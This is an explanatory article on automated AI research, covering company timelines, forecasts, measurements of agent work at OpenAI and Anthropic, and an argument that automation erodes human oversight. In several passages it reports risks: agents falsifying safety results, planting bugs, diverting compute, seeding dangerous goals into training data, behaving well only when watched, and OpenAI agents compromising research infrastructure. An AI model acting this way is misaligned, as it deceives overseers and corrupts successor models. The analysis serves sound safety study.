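# Automated AI research: faster capability gains and reduced human oversight

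## What is automated AI research, and why might it weaken human oversight?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI, including by writing code, running experiments, analysing results and, eventually, choosing what to work on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI companies already use agents (AI models that use tools, such as a code editor or a computing cluster, over many steps) to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

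This could create a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research and the research can produce more capable AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, says abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could arrive faster than people can measure them, assess the risk and test safeguards. It also says that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation of models does more to shape the next. Both developments affect human oversight, which is people's ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, and correct or stop it. How far and how fast this will go is uncertain, and the Institute sees reasons for both a slowdown and a speed-up.

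### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In later stages, including reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, so people learn what it does mostly by testing it. What they learn depends heavily on who does the testing and how carefully.

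Training runs are only part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on a catalogue of about 1,000 American jobs, divides the work into more than sixty tasks across six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at mathematics. Its leaders decide how much staff time and computing power to give this goal, and what to drop. Researchers design an approach, such as a new way of scoring partial proofs, and engineers build the code and datasets. The team runs small experiments, then a full-scale training run, during which it watches for faults and repairs a large cluster of chips when parts of it fail. Afterwards, it keeps the finished model stable for users. Staff analyse the results, including evaluations of what the model can do and whether it misbehaves. They report the findings to the people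 who decide whether to release the model, change it or start again. The team repeats these phases many times before a release.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the steps in AI research depend on one another. A new idea advances capabilities only when it reaches one of the company's core models. To get it there, researchers need evaluations to judge it, infrastructure to test it at scale, and a way to catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any point can hold up the rest.

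AI researchers told Epoch AI in 2024 interviews that they form hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time implementing them, though research needs both. An AI system that only implements could therefore free most of a researcher's day while leaving the researcher to choose what to try. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of AI use inside the company, describes roughly this situation. Its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still fall well short of them in choosing goals.

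### Assistance, automation and recursive self-improvement

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, little or no human involvement remains. Assistance turns into automation somewhere around 3. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. Future systems might also make progress by methods completely unlike human research, and a list of human tasks would then not show the change at all.

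*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a whole company. Agents automate most research and engineering once the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company that passed this test could still employ many people, and they could still make the large decisions.

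Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems design and train their own successors without needing human work. Fortune (2026) uses the term more loosely, for models built with "little human intervention", while the AI Security Institute reserves it for a process that needs none. Salvaggio (2026), a sceptic, asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in the phrase is. The question is fair because today a company full of people, chips and agents produces the next model, rather than a model alone.

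The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The current worry about oversight starts well before the machine Good imagined, which outdoes people at everything. It starts when agents do most of the research and people still choose its direction, which Anthropic thinks is the likely future. By then agents write the code, prepare the data and run the experiments, including the safety experiments. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents at this stage could falsify safety results, plant bugs in code, and divert compute to unapproved purposes. A model could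 do any of these without being able to build its successor alone. Clymer and colleagues treat rapid self-driven improvement to catastrophic abilities as a separate threshold, and they allow that AI may never cross it.

### What proponents expect to gain

OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit. It also expects more capable and better-aligned systems to help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.) Automated AI researchers can also do safety research. Fortune reports hopes that such systems might find new ways to make models follow human intentions, but also that many safety experts fear automated AI research.

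Anthropic also lists faster science as a benefit, because it thinks skills in AI research would transfer to other fields and make, for instance, drug trials more productive. Its model Mythos Preview has already produced a result in cyber defence, finding more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing.

Experts disagree about how soon the wider benefits would follow. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI companies, officials and academics. Some participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data and slow trial and error. Anthropic partly agrees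 with the second group, conceding that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If the doubters are right, companies could highly automate their AI research well before the public benefits from new cures. Toner and colleagues think such a lag would help by giving governments time to respond.

The companies making these forecasts also have a financial stake in them. Salvaggio discusses Anthropic's figures on its own automation alongside its plan to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

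### The argument in six premises

Toner and colleagues identify two ways in which automating AI research raises the risks from AI: people become less able to understand and control the research, and they have less time to deal with what it produces. The full argument has six premises, each of which could be false.

1. **Companies intend AI to do most AI research.** OpenAI has a public target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Intentions can change. OpenAI says that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A binding law or an agreement of that kind could keep people in the main role and make the premise false. So could a discovery that agents' research isn't worth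 the compute it uses. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards automation even where they dislike its effects. For now that looks right, because Anthropic's offer depends on a system for checking rivals that nobody has built.

2. **Automation speeds up capability gains.** The main doubt here comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science: when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that did not get faster limit the whole. If AI made four-fifths of research instantaneous and left the remaining fifth alone, research would go five times faster and never more than that, however good the agents became. The remaining fifth might be the choice of research programme, or the wait for compute. OpenAI itself says that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its counts of code and experiments. Whether gains would go on to compound depends on a contest between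 better AI researchers and diminishing returns, the subject of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Early evidence may not settle much, because a bottleneck to one observer is a source of future growth to another. But oversight could weaken even without the speed. In the scenario that Toner and colleagues call "fizzle", automation keeps rising while capabilities level off, so people do less and less of the work at an unremarkable pace.

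3. **Finding and fixing failures does not speed up as much.** Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures that trail behind changing capabilities. By their estimate most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and when they wrote, in April 2025, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before external release, with no means of tracking the ones at work inside companies. Project Glasswing shows the same lag on a small scale: once AI could find vulnerabilities by the thousand, patching them became the slow part. The premise fails if AI speeds up checking and repair as much as it speeds up everything else, and there is some evidence that it helps. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind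 them. A bug, however, eventually makes something break. A model that behaves well only under observation may give no such signal, so success with bugs is weak evidence about misalignment.

4. **People check a shrinking share of the work.** If output grows tenfold while the number of reviewers and their reading speed stay the same, the share they can read falls to a tenth of what it was. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. A company in that position can wait for its reviewers, which gives up some of the speed, or it can let changes through on other grounds, such as another model's approval. It can't have the full speed and full human review together. Toner and colleagues expect the research to leave fewer results that people can readily understand, as well as less time to read them. They also describe a way for the premise to fail: each round of automation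 might uncover new kinds of work that only people can do, which would keep them central even if progress were very fast. Or the premise could be true and fairly harmless. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to understand the safety-critical details thoroughly, which is a good deal less than everything. A small share might be enough, provided people can tell which details those are.

5. **People extend trust because the systems are useful, before evidence supports it.** Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions, as coding agents took over the troubleshooting. There is nothing sinister in that, but it is how reliance grows: the agent fixes the problem, and the researcher stops asking a colleague. Success at tasks is evidence of competence. It says much less about aims, since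 a model with unwanted aims could also do its tasks well. For the premise to be false, companies would have to demand evidence about aims before each widening of the agents' access. OpenAI has at least shown that it will take access away. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it now says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The restrictions came after the failure, though, and the premise is about what happens before one.

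6. **Failures therefore last longer and may pass into successor models.** Suppose a flaw takes three months to find. With a new generation every year, people can usually catch it before the successor is finished; with a new generation every month, three successors may already carry it. The routes for inheritance exist today. AI models filter training data and grade answers on a massive scale, Toner and colleagues report, and one company employee at their workshop had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models. A mistaken grader can therefore teach its mistake to the next model with no bad intent anywhere. Clymer and colleagues add the deliberate version, in which a misaligned agent slips dangerous goals into synthetic training data or fails to report harmful behaviour in a model it is evaluating. The premise would be false if such errors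 washed out in training, or if every model had to pass an independent check before it helped to build another. Anthropic considers both outcomes possible. Models might prove aligned and capable enough to find safety solutions that people have missed, or today's rare misalignments might compound from one generation to the next, more frequent and less understood each time. It also concedes that people may not manage to build the tools that would tell them which of the two is happening.

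## When do AI companies and forecasters expect AI to do most AI research?

The most specific public dates come from OpenAI. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. He also announced plans for a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025); Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) specifies March of that year. On the same stream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defined the AI researcher as a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". At the time, OpenAI's models could work on a problem for about five hours. The company planned to extend this with better algorithms and far more computing time, perhaps using whole data centres for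 a single important problem.

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, March 2026) reported that the first target was an "autonomous AI research intern" able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 system would consist of many agents, and Pachocki described it as "a whole research lab in a data center".

### Did OpenAI meet its first target?

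On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research intern milestone, "according to our measurements". It now defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its March definition covered tasks of the same length but described the intern as "autonomous". The forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance that OpenAI's system meets the stricter, autonomous version of the milestone at 43%.

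OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt the claim. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a task of a few days is several times longer. However, human interns also need plenty of help. The claim is doubtful by the March definition but believable by the September one, though OpenAI both set the target and judged the result.

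The 2028 target could loosen in the same way. In 2025 Pachocki described an AI researcher that works autonomously, while the September post describes one that works "under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible if a supervised researcher can still run a whole project alone. But OpenAI could truthfully declare success in March 2028 while its staff still choose the projects and approve the results, so the date is not a forecast of recursive self-improvement.

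### What other developers have said

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", roughly its term for AI that matches leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but criticizes its vagueness. Using a more precise definition, it estimates about a 6% chance that the prediction comes true. The deadline is now weeks away, and Anthropic's models are still weak at choosing research goals.

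Google DeepMind has been more guarded. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark surveyed the industry's aims in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. The strongest statement he quotes from Google DeepMind is that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible", which concerns safety research and gives no date. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* still counts the company with OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to build AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training. Axios treats this as recursive self-improvement, but a model could keep learning without designing a successor.

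Google also has capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Two of them cover the automation and acceleration of machine-learning research, and Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither. FutureSearch gives about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026, which Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) describes as a first for a released model. Each company writes its own thresholds, so these results are poor evidence of which company is ahead.

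Some start-ups exist solely to automate AI research. Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to do so, and Mirendil wants to build "systems that excel at AI R&D", according to Clark. In August 2026 four prominent computer scientists left Google to automate the scientific method. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes this new class of company as betting on recursive self-improvement, and warns of the marketing that now surrounds the word "recursive". Clark argues that so much investment should produce at least some progress. That seems right, but investors have funded plenty of technologies that arrived a decade late, so the amounts raised are weak evidence of when AI will do most AI research.

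### Why pursue something nobody knows how to do safely?

OpenAI admits in its September post that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published the same day, explains why the company is trying anyway.

OpenAI is focusing on automated research partly to stay competitive. Around 2017, it noticed that its projects kept improving as it gave them more compute. It concluded that it needed much larger computers to stay at the frontier, where it could influence how advanced AI affected the world. Pachocki thinks automated research would make compute matter even more, because compute would then produce the research as well as the model. He believes that focusing on it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried harder, but the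 company gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research.

Pachocki also explains why OpenAI hopes automated research will help safety. He argues that the useful safety methods of the past grew out of general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was key to the first AI assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when models began to reason in writing. But he considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He thinks other people's AI systems will be able to break into most computer networks, and that only powerful, aligned AI could secure those networks in time.

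The competitive reason holds for each company as long as its rivals carry on. Pachocki seems aware of this. He stresses that he isn't endorsing a great acceleration of AI research as the right choice for the field, and he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Defence is a better reason, because people who misuse AI won't stop when the companies do. But it is a reason to build good defensive systems, and a company could do much of that with its people in charge of the research.

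### What the forecasts are forecasts of

"Automated researcher" can mean several things, so forecasters who appear to disagree by years are sometimes predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses three milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the first, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two.

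| Milestone | What would count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some of a few days | OpenAI |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | AI Futures Project |
| Automated AI researcher | Delivers larger research projects autonomously | Harvey, quoting Pachocki |
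| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| No-human-involved AI R&D | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor by itself | Clark |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues |

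AI could be doing most AI research well before it reaches any of the last three milestones. Clymer and colleagues proposed testing whether a company would be hurt more by losing its AI agents than by losing half its researchers and engineers, and that test is easier to pass than any of the three. So a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher gives a late date for when AI will do most AI research.

In May 2026, Clark reluctantly concluded that there was a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involved happening by the end of 2028. He didn't expect it in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model, at least one well below the frontier, might train its successor from start to finish.

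Clark argues that AI research is mostly engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. He says AI is already very good at most of those steps, so even an uncreative system could advance the field, though more slowly than one with original ideas. The argument is weakest where it moves from engineering to research. Clark thinks AI may already be able to automate all of the engineering, but he says it is unclear how much of the research it can do, and he relies on scaling to supply the creativity. In one test he cites, agents try to improve small open models by further training. As of April 2026, the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for the versions tuned by companies' own researchers. Clark expects such gaps to close within months, as they have on many earlier tests. He may well be right about this test, but a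 company's research programme has no known answers to check results against.

### The AI 2027 authors change their minds twice

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were somewhat later because the possible dates stretch much further after 2027 than before it. Many readers took the title as a prediction, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

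AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was then late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Soon afterwards, the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that the group could not confidently name a specific year.

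By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*. Their dates barely changed in August, but the method improved. The group had been extrapolating time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, without knowing what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract one from that speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, when engineers go from 1.5 times their speed without AI to 2 times, the remainder doubles from 0.5 to 1. The next doubling would bring them to 3 times, and the forecasters continue the series until it reaches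 the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts within days. All six now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of them, had previously put the chance of reaching that milestone before 2029 at 50%. The six forecasters' estimates of the chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In a chart that Way Into AI reproduces, the individual *AI 2027* authors' dates for AI that beats top human experts range from September 2027 to September 2028.

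They tried several methods, with these results for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in how much faster Anthropic's staff report working with AI gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI has automated gives late 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

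The rough agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because each method depends on evidence about Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would shift together. The February date also relies on a model that failed for reasons the group says it couldn't firmly establish. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026, which is the speed-up the group now infers from METR's report. To reach February 2027, the group kept that model and discarded the runs that didn't fit. This is a legitimate way to update, but it relies on the model's predictions for a kind of future to which the model had given a low probability. When the group also required the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates moved later.

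The simpler extrapolation from research taste is more persuasive because it gives a date of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. Its weakness is that it requires a numerical estimate of research taste.

### Slower forecasts

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the same evidence and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. He worries that the new forecasts treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. When a process speeds itself up, small errors in the measured acceleration produce large errors in the predicted date, and the measurements are noisy.

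Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, published a more sceptical forecast in 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Redwood argues that for full automation of AI research to be near at the beginning of 2028, a system would by then need to complete tasks that take a person a month, with 80% reliability. Redwood thinks this is unlikely, and that even a company with such a system would be unlikely to cover the remaining distance in time. Most paths to full automation before 2028 would therefore need a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trends. Redwood does accept that there is a reasonable case that the evidence of 2025 made full automation by 2033 more likely.

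Some of this is now out of date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 did significantly better than its author had expected, and that Opus 4.6 then beat the author's raised expectations. But the surprise was largest for software tasks whose results are easy to check, and the forecast's second step concerns everything else. Before METR's report, one forecaster discussing the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still put the median for full automation of AI research at about early 2031, with a 25% chance by mid-2028, and on reflection leaned slightly later.

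Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that he and Lifland disagree mostly about what benchmarks measure. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Another year of excellent scores wouldn't refute this view, but a research team getting much more done because of AI would count against it. This is why estimates of real acceleration led many forecasters to change their views when rising scores had not.

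### How earlier forecasts have done

Most people underestimated AI progress over the past eighteen months, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. So did Todd, whose March 2025 article had drawn complaints that he believed the companies' hype. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. This record is short and comes from a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who tended to be optimistic would have scored well.

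Kokotajlo's record is longer. In 2021 he wrote a description of AI up to 2026 that was described on the blog Astral Codex Ten as remarkably accurate. The praise is not neutral, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*. Two of the misses were events he predicted too late. He expected AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025 and American limits on chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022.

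Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the average made the predictions look too accurate, because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The critic considered AI's effect on the speed of AI research more important, and there the speedup was only 17% of what was predicted.

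That was a good objection in early 2026, but by November the comparison had reversed. In the scenario, AI speeds up overall progress by 1.7 times in about April 2027, so Lifland and colleagues now put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the reversal may be due to measurement, because the February figure was the forecasters' own estimate, while the November one depends on METR's study of a single company. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). But if METR is even roughly right, the forecasters' big revision in December 2025, when they lowered the speed-ups they expected before full automation, made their forecasts less accurate.

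Todd's finding about company leaders suggests a wide range of arrival dates for OpenAI's automated researcher, which Altman announced 29 months before its March 2028 target. If leaders are typically up to a year late regardless of how far ahead they predict, it should arrive by March 2029. If delays instead grow in proportion to the wait, so that it takes up to three times as long as promised, it could arrive as late as early 2033. Eighteen months of scored forecasts aren't enough to tell which pattern holds.

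## How much AI research do AI systems do today?

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the AI research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. This is the most direct answer available, and it is Anthropic's own estimate, from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, one level below the top. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, collaboration between Claude and a person, or higher. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

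IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind a level of automation.

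Claude graded its own share of the work, using records that only Anthropic can see. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these, which would help. The sample may also miss some of what people do, because a decision over lunch to drop a project leaves less of a written trace than a week of coding. Claude's share grew at least twenty-six-fold in six months without Claude becoming twenty-six times as useful, because an index that counts how much work has passed a threshold can rise sharply when many tasks improve slightly.

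Before June 2026, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked, according to figures the company has published. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, which eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours. This total includes the subagents that other agents start. The median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to more than $600 by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, according to the chart that Willison (2026) describes. Over a working year, that would come to about $150,000 per person. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day, and by November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

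These figures all measure effort, so an agent that runs for ten hours and achieves nothing adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in the same time. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers, so the median describes a more varied group than the word suggests.

### What agents do in each phase

AI has taken over the most work in the building phase, where people used to write the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff disagree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code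 in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes helped Anthropic, but they did not save it four years of labour, because it was never going to assign someone to them for that long.

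Agents are also much worse at some kinds of code than others. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's November figures, agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. A company could truthfully say that AI writes most of its code while its engineers still struggle through the parts that agents can't do.

In the running phase, agents watch training runs, repair infrastructure and answer the technical questions that researchers used to ask each other. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. Fewer people now post in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation,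 and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two or three days.

OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company had also acquired much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

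Agents are being used more for analysis and communication, but there is little evidence that they do this work well. OpenAI found that agents did more of every category of research work in August than in January. But fluent summaries of failed experiments would add to that growth, and agents wrote such summaries in Epoch AI's test of whole research projects, described later in this section.

The remaining work is design and decision-making. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. That is limited evidence of how much the agents decide, because OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An experiment may take thousands of lines of code but only one sentence to approve, so agents could influence many decisions while writing very little about planning. OpenAI also says explicitly that people still set its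 research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence of who makes the decisions.

### How often do the agents succeed?

Anthropic sorts Claude's coding sessions by difficulty. In the hardest group, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A Claude model again judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

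OpenAI's results look less impressive. Udinmwen reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, and that most of the longer tasks that succeeded needed some help from people.

The two companies define both difficulty and success differently, so their rates don't show that Anthropic's agents are much better. Both companies' rates also depend on which tasks staff choose to give to agents. As staff learn what agents are good at, they may hand over more of that work, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. They may also become more ambitious and hand over harder tasks, which would hide real improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move its rates in the short term. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome its automated classifier couldn't determine. Those are probably more common in work where results are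 hard to judge quickly, so its rates mostly describe work that is easy to check.

A fixed task avoids these problems. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The revised code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

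Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, and on this task it is. But the task suits AI very well, because the model has one number to improve and can run the code to see whether each change helped. The result also doesn't mean that a researcher with such a model works 52 times faster, or even 13 times faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much smaller the effect on a person's time can be. METR randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models to help them speed up a similar piece of code, a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which saved them a little under half their time. This pilot study compared two AI models, so it can't show how much time either one saves compared with having no AI.

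### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, most of them in software and some in AI research, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

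The time horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, so the model itself might finish much sooner. The model would also fail half the time on tasks of that length, so no one could rely on it for them.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. METR then added harder ones. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original trend. At the new rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and the best public model of November 2027 would have an even chance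 of completing a task that takes a person almost seven working weeks.

METR is independent of the companies, so this is stronger evidence than their own success rates. Even so, a 27-hour time horizon is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that agents complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks without help. By the same definition, the time horizon for OpenAI's daily work would be roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The comparison is crude because OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, and an agent that received help might have succeeded without it. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The article adds that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

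The most likely explanation is that a test task has to include everything needed to solve it and a way to score the answer. A colleague's request usually depends on unwritten context, such as what the team tried last month or how much accuracy it would give up for speed. If this explanation is right, time horizons are a much better measure of how quickly AI is improving than of how much of a researcher's job it can do.

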